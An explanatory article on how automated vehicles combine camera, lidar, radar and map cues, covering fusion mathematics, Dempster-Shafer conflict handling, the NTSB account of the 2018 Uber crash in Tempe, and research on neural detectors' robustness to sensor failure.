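# How automated driving systems handle misleading or conflicting cues, and the redundancy they require

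## What an automated vehicle knows about the road, and how a cue can mislead it

An automated vehicle is a car, van or lorry in which a computer does some or all of the driving. The computer relies on cues, which are pieces of information about the road that could change what the vehicle does, such as a radar return, the colour of a traffic light, a speed limit in a stored map, or the brake lights of the car in front. Any cue can be wrong, and two cues can conflict, so manufacturers fit several sources of information and combine them in software. Engineers still argue about how many sources a vehicle needs and what it should do when they conflict.

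### Driver assistance and automated driving

A lot depends on whether a person is there to catch a mistake. In driver assistance, a system steers and brakes while a human supervises it and remains responsible. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular city in ordinary weather, without a human driver supervising. The standards body SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. TechSpot places Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at Level 2, which is driver assistance, and the driverless taxis of Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo at Level 4, which is automated driving within limits (for Waymo, mapped areas).

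The name "Full Self-Driving" can cause confusion. On the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of the Model Y owner's manual, Tesla tells the owner "You are driving Model Y at all times" and warns that in rare cases the system may not stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light. A cabin camera monitors the driver's attention. If the driver ignores repeated warnings and does not take the wheel, the car sounds a chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so its software must recognise without help when to use a fallback, usually a controlled stop in a low-risk place.

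Tesla now has both kinds on the road. Its Robotaxi service began unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). By early September, the Cybercab had joined the Robotaxi fleet in Austin, as Jewiss reported in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026). The Cybercab is a Level 4 two-seater that normally has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026).

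### From sensor to steering

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a junction with a stop sign, and a cyclist is approaching the same junction from the right. At a comfortable braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, the car needs about 48 metres to stop (its speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate), so the software must decide to stop while the sign is still small and distant. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, groups the work into seeing, thinking and acting. Engineers usually divide it into seven stages.

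Sensors first convert light, laser reflections and radio echoes into numbers, along with signals from the car itself, such as wheel rotation and acceleration. At this stage, a stop sign is represented only as a patch of red pixels and a cluster of laser points.

Localisation combines those numbers with a prior map, which is made before the drive and shows lanes, signs, signals and speed limits in detail. It works out the car's position and heading on that map, for example 60 metres short of the stop line in the right-hand lane. Satellite positioning can be several metres out. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, drift because small errors build up as the software adds successive measurements. The car therefore also needs fixed references around it. Automotive Dive reported that Waymo's vehicles match their maps against live sensor data to find their precise location.

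Detection turns images and laser points into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and usually a confidence score. Here the list should include a stop sign and a bicycle. Detection can fail to report an object that is there (a miss) or report one that isn't (a false alarm).

Tracking links these lists over time. The bicycle in one camera frame and the bicycle in the next become a single object with a speed and a direction, and a sign that is missed in one frame out of ten stays on the list. Prediction then uses the tracked objects and the lane layout to produce possible futures, each with a probability. For example, the cyclist will probably ride straight across but might turn.

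Planning receives all of this plus the route and the traffic rules. It produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. For example, the car may need to slow down, stop at the line, wait for the cyclist and then go. Control converts the trajectory into steering, brake and motor commands, then compares the car's actual motion with the plan and corrects the difference. If the road is wet and the car is slowing less than it should, control applies the brakes earlier or harder.

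The stages run independently, at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone that detects objects about 30 times a second, updates its three-dimensional map twice a second and replans ten times a second. A car at 50 km/h with the same rates would travel about half a metre between detections and 7 metres between map updates. Errors in one stage also carry over into later ones. If detection misses the stop sign and the map does not contain it, the planner will work as designed and still produce a smooth trajectory straight through the junction.

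Newer systems blur these boundaries. An end-to-end system learns the whole process of turning sensor data into driving commands. Gammelli and colleagues argue that the separate functions still exist in such systems, since a robot must still see, think and act to some degree. But blurring the boundaries affects how easily an engineer can find a fault. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a magazine essay comparing Waymo and Tesla, Miller writes that Waymo trains its networks together but keeps perception and planning distinct, so that its engineers can tell a misperception from a bad decision. Tesla's system, he writes, turns images into commands with no way to be certain why the car braked.

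### What each source measures well and badly

Cameras are passive sensors that record whatever light arrives. They are well suited to reading signs and signals, which road authorities designed for human eyes and which carry their meaning in colour and text, but they depend on the lighting. They also do not measure distance, so software has to infer it, for instance by comparing two views of the same object from slightly different positions. The shift between the views, in pixels, equals the focal length (also in pixels) times the gap between the cameras, divided by the distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a gap of 30 centimetres, a sign 50 metres away shifts by 12 pixels, and one 100 metres away by 6. Underestimating the shift by one pixel places the nearer sign about 5 metres too far away and the farther one 20 metres too far. Software can estimate the shift to within less than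 a pixel and can use other clues, such as familiar sizes, but the error still grows roughly with the square of the distance.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The distance is the speed of light times the round-trip time, divided by two, so a pulse returns from 50 metres in about a third of a millionth of a second, and a timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the result by only 15 centimetres. Many pulses together trace the shape of a scene, by day or night. Lidar cannot tell red from green on a traffic light, because it measures the reflection of its own pulse and not the light that the lamp gives out. Rain, snow and fog scatter the pulses. Stop signs are highly reflective, and strong reflections can distort the measured points around them. Waymo (2026) lists avoiding that distortion among the improvements in its newest lidar.

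Radar sends out radio waves and measures how long they take to return and how far their frequency has shifted. The shift directly gives an object's speed towards or away from the car. Motion across the line of sight produces no shift, so radar gives less help with something crossing straight ahead. Radar also measures direction coarsely, because the angle of its narrowest beam, in radians, is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With a wavelength of 4 millimetres, typical for cars, and an antenna 10 centimetres across, the beam is 2 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, and two objects side by side at the same distance and speed can merge into one. Imaging radars such as Waymo's reduce this problem with denser measurements. Radar's long wavelength also lets it pass through fog and spray that would scatter a laser. Rain and snow still seem to have some effect, since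 Waymo lists better performance in both among the gains of its latest radar, so Miller is a little generous in calling radar "serenely unaffected" by bad weather.

Weather and darkness do not affect a prior map, and it can include a stop sign that is still out of sight round a bend. But it records the road as it was on the day of the survey, so the map alone cannot show that a crew has since moved the sign. It can also be incomplete. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page from an older Tesla manual, warned that even the latest map data did not include every light and stop sign, and that the car might ignore a junction hidden from its cameras by a tree or a large vehicle. If a sign is both hidden and missing from the map, the car has no direct cue to stop. Some corrections still arrive by telephone. Under Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, emergency crews can call and ask the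 company to divert Robotaxis around a road closure or construction work.

### The two main approaches in 2026

Waymo uses all four sources. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and an array of external microphones for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views all around the vehicle. The system runs on an electric van called the Ojai, which Waymo opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. Garcia (2026) reported in *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles* that the older Jaguar cars remain in service there. The Jaguars carry the fifth-generation system, which has 29 cameras and five lidars by Electrek's count, so two Waymo taxis on the same street may have rather different sensors.

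Tesla relies on cameras. Its manual describes a computer that models the car's surroundings from cameras facing front, rear, left and right, and says that recent map data makes the system more accurate. Miller counts eight external cameras on current cars. He also writes that Tesla quietly brought radar back in late 2023, but the manual page lists only cameras as the input to that model, and he describes the Cybercab as having neither radar nor lidar. Whether cameras alone are enough is the industry's best-known dispute. Waymo reported nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, while Tesla's fleet had reached about one million by the time the Cybercab entered service, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

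### Four ways a cue can mislead

More equipment gives a vehicle more cues, but not necessarily more reliable ones. A cue can mislead the vehicle in four ways, and an extra sensor helps much more with some of these than with others.

The sensor may be impaired. When the winter sun sits low behind a stop sign, for example, glare can wash out the camera image and hide the sign. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists direct sun, low light, rain, snow and fog as conditions that can significantly degrade performance. Dirt on the lens has a similar effect. One defence is software that detects when a sensor is no longer trustworthy (degradation detection). Another is a different type of sensor, though this is only a partial defence here because lidar could still detect an eight-sided plate on a post but could not read the word on it.

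An automated vehicle can misinterpret a correct sensor reading. When steam rises from a manhole on a cold morning, lidar correctly measures the distance to the cloud of droplets, but the software classifies the cloud as a solid object and the car brakes unnecessarily. Failing to detect a real obstacle can be fatal. Miller recounts two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas using the company's Autopilot driver assistance hit the sides of white lorries crossing the highway. By his account, the vision systems failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. A sharper camera may not correct such errors, but a second sensor can if it responds to a different property of the object. Radar, for example, passes through the steam.

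A cue can also be real but not apply to the car. If a roadside billboard shows a photograph of a stop sign, the detection software correctly finds a red octagon with the word STOP, but no driver should stop for it. Lidar helps somewhat, because it would show a flat board several metres wide. It helps much less with a more common case, a real traffic light that governs the neighbouring lane. In remarks covered in Lidar News' *Tesla’s Vision-Based Approach to Autonomous Driving*, Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's director of AI, said the system has to work out where the lights are, what they show and which of them are relevant to the car. To judge relevance, it needs to know how the lanes and signals fit together, from a map or from the images themselves.

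Finally, two valid cues may call for different actions. If the light is green but an ambulance is coming, the car should wait, even though the software has read the light correctly and the light applies to its lane. Waymo says its microphones can often pick up a siren, and the direction it is travelling, before the vehicle comes into view. A milder conflict occurs on almost any motorway, where the surrounding traffic keeps to a different speed from the one on the sign. Tesla lets owners choose a percentage above the detected limit so that the car can match the flow, and reminds them that they are responsible for its speed. Even perfect sensors would not resolve these conflicts, because both are about what to do, which the planning software has to decide.

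## Combining measurements and noticing when they conflict

Two sensors can measure the same thing and give different answers. This conflict is more basic than the one an ambulance creates at a green light, and it arises earlier, before the system decides what to do. For example, radar might put the car ahead at 40 metres and the camera might put it at 60. Sensor fusion, which combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, must handle such differences in a fraction of a second. The classical method treats each reading as a value with a known margin of error and combines the values using probability theory. Gammelli and colleagues call this view the backbone of modern perception, although neural networks now learn much of the weighting from data.

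### Deciding which readings belong together

Averaging readings of 40 and 60 makes sense only if both are of the same car. Engineers call matching readings to objects association, and it works only if the readings share one set of coordinates and one clock. A camera that points one degree away from its recorded direction misplaces a car 60 metres ahead by about a metre to the side. Delays cause similar errors. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a radar reading taken at 1.000 seconds that reaches the fusion software at 1.030 seconds. If the gap to the car ahead is shrinking by 20 metres a second, software that treats the reading as new will place the car 60 centimetres too far away. The remedy is to record when each reading was taken, keep a short history, and recompute from that time when a reading arrives late.

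The software then predicts where each object it is already tracking should appear, and considers only the readings inside a region around that prediction, called a gate. In dense traffic, gating can cut the candidates for one object from dozens to a handful. If several remain, the simplest method pairs objects with readings so that the total mismatch is smallest, using each reading only once. It is fast, but it keeps only one set of matches, so it may swap the identities of two pedestrians who cross paths. Joint probabilistic data association updates each object with all the plausible readings, weighted by how likely each match is, and reports a larger uncertainty when those readings disagree. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several possible sets of matches for a few frames and drops the ones that later readings make unlikely. Both need more computing than the simplest method, and a cue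 such as coat colour may be enough to tell the pedestrians apart with less.

### Weighting two readings

Suppose the radar's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, which means that about two thirds of its readings fall within half a metre of the truth. The camera's standard deviation is 3 metres. The usual rule weights each reading x by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation σ:

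x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The radar's weight is 1/0.25, or 4, and the camera's is 1/9, or about 0.11, so the radar counts 36 times as much. The combined estimate is 40.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.49 metres. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this is the most likely distance given the two readings, and its stated uncertainty is always smaller than the better sensor's.

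The formula for the combined uncertainty uses the two variances but not the readings, so it gives 0.49 metres whether the camera puts the car at 41 metres, 60 metres or 600. Planning software that is given a distance of 40.5 metres, plus or minus half a metre, receives no indication that one sensor placed the car 20 metres further away.

### Testing whether the readings fit

To catch the conflict, the software has to compare the gap between the readings with the gap that ordinary errors would produce:

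d² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If the stated error margins are right and both sensors are measuring the same thing, this normalised squared difference follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and stays below 6.6 in 99% of cases. For the radar and the camera it is 400 divided by 9.25, or about 43. Ordinary errors would produce a gap that large roughly once in 20 billion pairs of measurements, so the software should not average these two. The same calculation sets the size of the gates used in association. With two measured quantities, such as distance and direction, the 99% threshold rises to about 9.2.

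A failed test does not show which reading is wrong, or even that either is. The radar may have detected a car at 40 metres and the camera a lorry at 60, in which case both are right and the software should track two objects. Alternatively, the camera's distance estimate may be wrong, the radar may have detected an echo from a roadside barrier, or the engineers may have assumed error margins that are too small.

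Passing the test doesn't prove much either when one sensor is imprecise. If the camera's standard deviation were 8 metres, the same 20-metre gap would score 6.2 and pass. The error in a camera's distance estimate grows steeply with distance, so a camera and a radar can differ widely about a faraway car and still pass the test. The threshold is also a compromise, because at 99% the software discards one good reading in a hundred, while a more lenient threshold admits more bad ones.

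### Updating the estimate over time

A vehicle can combine its current pair of readings with those from a moment ago. The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and updating. Suppose that a tenth of a second ago the filter's estimate of the distance to the car ahead was 42.5 metres, with a variance of 0.36, and that the gap was closing at 20 metres a second.

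The prediction step moves the estimate forward to 40.5 metres. The other driver may have braked or accelerated in the meantime, so the filter also raises the variance, say to 0.50. Then a radar reading of 40.0 metres arrives, with a variance of 0.25. The filter computes a gain, which is the prediction's share of the total variance, by dividing 0.50 by 0.75 to get two thirds. It moves the estimate two thirds of the way from the prediction to the reading, to about 40.2 metres, and reduces the variance to 0.17. A real filter applies the same logic with matrices, so that it can estimate position, speed and acceleration together.

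When the camera's reading of 60 metres arrives, the filter compares it with the updated estimate and rejects it, because the normalised squared difference is again about 43. The history identifies which reading is the outlier, which the two sensors could not do by themselves. This works only if the history is sound. A filter that has locked on to a false echo, and whose variance is too small, will reject correct readings one after another.

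Gammelli and colleagues recommend monitoring the normalised squared difference between each sensor's readings and the filter's predictions over time. If one sensor's values stay too high, something is wrong with its calibration, its timing or its assumed error. In their example, a camera's values stay too high during a storm while the radar's remain normal. The software raises the camera's variance, which gives its readings less weight, and lets the weight recover when the rain stops. If a sensor's readings are always off by the same amount, the filter can instead estimate that offset as one more unknown and subtract it.

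The software also has to decide when to start and stop tracking an object. A common rule is to accept a new object only after a certain number of detections in the last few frames. Requiring three detections at ten frames a second suppresses many false alarms, but it delays the reaction by at least a fifth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres. If a cyclist passes behind a parked van, the filter keeps predicting the cyclist's position with growing uncertainty, and the software stops tracking the cyclist only after a set time without a detection.

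### Errors that sensors share

This arithmetic assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, and often they are not. Two cameras behind the same windscreen face the same glare. Two tracking programs may rely on the same map, or one may already have used the other's readings. If two estimates have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, their average has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. If σ is 1 metre, the average has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres with no correlation and 0.95 metres with a correlation of 0.8, so in the second case the extra estimate adds almost nothing. Software that assumes independence reports 0.71 metres in both cases. With ten estimates and a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, it reports 0.32 metres when the true figure is about 0.91, and a planner that relies on the lower figure will leave far too small a margin.

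The consistency test does little to detect errors that two sensors share, because those errors cancel when the software subtracts one reading from the other. For example, if both sensors place a car 5 metres too far away, their readings still match.

Covariance intersection is a more cautious way to combine estimates when nobody knows how far their errors are related. For a single quantity, it replaces the sum of the inverse variances with a weighted average:

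1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

The software chooses ω, a number between 0 and 1, to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. The weights add up to one, so evidence shared by both estimates cannot count twice. For a single distance, the best choice is to keep the more precise estimate. The method is more useful when the sources have different strengths. Suppose one source locates a car to within 0.5 metres along the road and 2 metres across it, and another to within 2 metres along and 0.5 across. Ordinary fusion gives an uncertainty of 0.49 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection, with ω at one half, gives 0.69 metres. This is less precise, but according to Gammelli and colleagues it remains valid whatever the correlation is. That guarantee depends on realistic error margins for each input. If both sources are 5 metres out but have stated margins of half a metre, covariance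 intersection will pass the error on.

### Conflicts about what an object is

Categories such as "pedestrian" and "lorry" can't be averaged the way distances can. One way to combine evidence about categories is Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer published in 1976, building on work by Arthur Dempster. Ordinary probability divides 100% among the individual answers. Dempster-Shafer theory also lets a source assign weight, called mass, to a group of answers such as "pedestrian or cyclist", or to the whole list, which amounts to "don't know". Suppose a camera assigns 0.6 to "pedestrian", 0.3 to "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0.1 to the whole list. The belief in a cyclist is 0, because no evidence points specifically to one, but the plausibility of a cyclist is 0.4, the sum of the two masses that allow for one.

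Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning the product to the answers that both masses allow. The products of masses with no answer in common add up to the conflict, K. The rule discards these products and divides the rest by 1 − K so that the total is one again.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticized that last step in 1979 with an example about two doctors. Doctor A is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Doctor B is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and the product of their beliefs in it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The conflict is the remaining 0.9999, so the last step divides 0.0001 by 0.0001 and makes the tumour certain. A vehicle could make the same error if its camera were 99% sure of a pedestrian, its lidar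 were 99% sure of a vehicle, and both gave 1% to a bicycle. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would also make the bicycle certain, so avoiding Dempster-Shafer theory does not avoid the problem.

Some defenders accept the result. Daniel points out in *Several Notes on Belief Combination* that a mass of zero rules an answer out completely. If both doctors are fully reliable and independent, doctor A has excluded concussion, doctor B has excluded meningitis, and only a tumour is left. On this view the mistake is in the inputs, since hardly any real source deserves that much trust. A little doubt changes the outcome substantially. If the camera and the lidar each move one percentage point from their top answer to "don't know", the same rule gives 49% to a pedestrian, 49% to a vehicle and only 1.5% to a bicycle. Daniel's version of the doctors example, which includes more doubt, gives 55% to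 concussion, 35% to meningitis and about 1% to a tumour.

Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that Zadeh had modelled the situation badly. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, follows his argument by rebuilding the problem so that each doctor chooses from a different list of two diagnoses and at least one doctor is right. Dempster's rule then gives 98% to "meningitis or concussion". *DSmT*, a paper promoting a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. That is true, but an engineer can modify the model, and probably should.

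Other researchers responded by changing the rule. Ronald Yager's version moves the conflicting weight to "don't know", which gets 99.99% of the total. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's version moves it to the combination of the conflicting answers, so "meningitis or concussion" gets 98%. Philippe Smets's version keeps the conflict as a separate quantity. In *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, which uses 90% and 10% in place of 99% and 1%, that quantity is 0.99. Smets interpreted it as a sign that the true answer might be missing from the list. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, thinks this is unnecessary because one can add "something else" to the list from the start.

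Conflicting sources can also be combined by averaging. Dezert, Tchamova and Han argued for this in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, using an electrical circuit with two branches, one for each diagnosis. One branch sent 90% of its current to a lamp for meningitis, the other sent 90% to a lamp for concussion, and both sent the remaining 10% to a lamp for a tumour. With both branches on, the meningitis and concussion lamps each received about 45% of the total current and the tumour lamp about 10%. But currents add when two branches feed the same lamp, so the circuit could hardly have done anything except average, and the result does not show that evidence should be combined the same way.

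The simplest advice is to check K and distrust the result when the conflict is high. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that the theory provides no basis for choosing a threshold, such as one that accepts a conflict of 0.6999 but rejects 0.7001. The 99% threshold for distances is also arbitrary, but it corresponds to a known rate of wrongly rejected readings. Zadeh later proposed a stricter condition with Ralescu in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013). It uses a table with a row for every case and a column for each source, where each entry lists the answers that the source allows. Two sources can be combined only if some such table exists in which their entries overlap in every row. No such table exists for the two doctors, so the rule should not be used on them.

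Independence matters here as much as it does for distances. Wilson derives Dempster's rule from a few explicit assumptions, but concedes that it is often hard to judge whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Daniel warns that several sensors measuring the same property count only as one repeated argument, even if they work separately. For a vehicle, the Dubois-Prade answer seems the most useful of these, because "pedestrian or vehicle", though vague, is enough to justify slowing down.

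### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The test vehicle did not slow down for her, although it had lidar, radar and cameras, and its system reported no sensor failure. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the SUV was travelling at 71 km/h.

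Uber's software predicted an object's path from its classification and past positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The NTSB's timeline shows how often the classification changed.

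| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
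| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; alarm sounds and software plans to slow gradually |

The software first discarded the radar's estimate of the woman's speed 5.2 seconds before impact, when it treated the lidar detection as a new object with no known velocity. Each time it changed her label after that, it again discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. It should have kept that evidence, because only the label had changed, not the object. A tracker can estimate sideways speed from positions alone, without knowing whether it is following a bicycle or a car. At 3.9 seconds, the SUV was still 74 metres from the point of impact, and steady braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared would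 have stopped it in time.

The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the pedestrian's crossing from her observed movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

The software delayed braking for one second after it recognised the emergency. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

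Even without the delay, the software would have reduced the car's speed by only about 13 km/h. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but a limit on how quickly braking could build up meant that it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, and it detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid the crash, the vehicle needed either an earlier warning, which the tracking history could have supplied, or much sharper braking. Volvo's own emergency braking system might have braked sharply enough, but Uber's setup switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear.

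The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It expected an experimental system to make errors, and faulted Uber for having too few safeguards against them.

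Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That is encouraging, though the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how often the software would brake unnecessarily at the speed of the Tempe crash.

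## How neural networks weigh cameras, lidar and radar

The formulas in the previous section weight each reading by an error margin that an engineer can look up and change. Most current detectors learn the weighting from data instead. They merge the sensor data earlier, before identifying any objects, so weak evidence from two sensors can add up to a detection that neither would support alone. But it is hard to tell how much the result depends on each sensor.

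### Merging the sensors on a grid

A typical detector divides the area around the car into a grid of cells seen from above, known as a bird's-eye view. One neural network processes the lidar points and another processes the camera images. Each produces a feature map, which holds a list of numbers for every cell. The networks learn to produce whatever numbers help detection, so the numbers rarely correspond to a clear quantity such as distance in metres.

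Lidar points have measured positions, so they are easy to assign to cells. Image features are harder to place. In one common method, the network estimates the probability of each distance for each part of the image, then spreads the features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. If it overestimates the distance to a cyclist, the cyclist's image features land in cells behind those containing the cyclist's lidar points.

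The detector then merges the two maps. BEVFusion, a widely used design, stacks the two lists of numbers for each cell and applies a convolution, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the numbers in a cell and its neighbours. Including the neighbours helps correct small misalignments. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, compared this method with simpler ones, such as averaging the maps, and with attention. An attention layer computes its weights from the data by comparing a lidar feature with the camera features and giving more weight to the ones that match best. Finally, the network's detection head turns the merged map into a list of objects, each with a type, a box and a confidence score.

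### Why nobody can look up the weights

Suppose a much simplified detector reports an object in a cell when 0.3 times the camera feature plus 0.8 times the lidar feature exceeds 0.7. If both features are 1, the total is 1.1 and the detector reports the object. If the lidar fails and its feature drops to 0, the total is 0.3 and the detector misses the object, even though the camera image is as clear as before.

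BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar, has about 41 million learned parameters, and after the first merging layer almost every number it computes mixes data from both sensors. Many layers also set negative values to zero, so a given part of the network may pass on camera information in one scene and block it in the next. The balance between the sensors therefore changes with the input. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) object in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* that engineers cannot query this balance before deployment.

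After a network has processed an input, engineers can work out how much each sensor contributed to the output. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, run the network once with all sensors and record how each layer scaled or blocked its inputs. They then hold those settings fixed and pass each sensor's data through separately. With the settings fixed, the network is linear, so the camera, radar and lidar contributions, plus a constant term, add up to the original output. This could help an investigator explain why a system missed a pedestrian, but it does not predict how the network will weigh the sensors in a scene it has not yet processed.

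### Losing a whole sensor

Another way to measure a network's dependence on a sensor is to remove that sensor's data and score the network's output. Most of these experiments use nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, one lidar and five radars. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a detector finds more of the labelled objects, falls when it raises false alarms, and is averaged over object types.

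Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, list results for seven camera-lidar detectors with ordinary training. The detectors score between 67 and 71 with both sensors and between 56 and 62 without cameras, but all seven score 0.0 or 0.1 without lidar. A camera-only detector scores 32.6, so the images still contain plenty of information. Essl and colleagues measured nearly the same drop in BEVFusion when lidar was removed, from 66.9 to 1.1.

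The likely cause is the same as in the simplified example. Lidar gives such precise positions that the network learns to depend on it, and the later layers never receive an empty lidar map in training. An obvious remedy is to remove one sensor at random during training, but the results depend heavily on how engineers do it.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, ordinary training | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
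| BEVFusion, sensors removed at random in training | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 57.1 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

Randomly removing sensors during training, with no other change, made BEVFusion worse in every condition except the loss of lidar. Grace-BEV, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, first trains a camera path on its own. It then trains the layers that combine the paths, removing lidar from a quarter of the examples and cameras from another quarter, and finally adjusts the whole network. Without lidar, Grace-BEV performs about as well as the camera-only detector, which is probably the best that camera network can do. MEFormer does better, but it has about twice as many parameters. The training also has to include the type of failure the system needs to handle. When lidar was never removed during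 training, the Grace-BEV design scored only 5.2 without it.

Grace-BEV uses a learned number to balance two ways of placing image features on the grid, one guided by lidar and one independent of it. The lidar-guided share averages 81% with clean data and still about 49% with no lidar data at all. Zhang and colleagues warn that this number is not a calibrated measure of the lidar's reliability.

### When bad data is worse than none

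*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) studies sensors that remain connected, synchronised and calibrated but deliver poor data, a fault that is harder to notice than a missing sensor. A blurred image still produces a feature map of the normal size, and the merging layers process it as usual. On the KITTI driving dataset, a detector called Focals Conv-F scored 85.9 for finding cars in clean data, but 45.1 in simulated fog, 42.0 in rain and 34.6 in snow.

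Their remedy adds small networks that correct the features just before the detector uses them. The networks initially leave the features unchanged, and training on artificially corrupted data adjusts them but not the original detector. This raised the scores to 60.3 in fog, 62.2 in rain and 54.7 in snow, without lowering the score on clean data. A large gap remains. RoboFusion, which uses a large pretrained image model and filters out noise, has published scores of 85.3 in snow and 88.0 on clean data, but its set-up differs, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

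Adding a second sensor can make the result worse. In the fourth of five levels of simulated snow, BEVFusion scored 7.0 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, while CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, scored 11.9. On clean data, BEVFusion scored more than 10 points higher than CenterPoint. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same problem in the related task of labelling every lidar point, where leading methods lost between 5 and 16 points when sensors failed or calibration drifted. A network that estimates how reliable the image features are and gives poor ones less weight lost only 1.2 points when sensors failed, while a strong competing method lost about 5.

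Misalignment between camera and lidar can do similar damage even when both sensors work perfectly. Essl and colleagues report that the most severe misalignment reduced BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score from 70.3 to 42.4, below the 53.6 it scored with no cameras. The score combines mAP with errors in position, size, speed and other properties.

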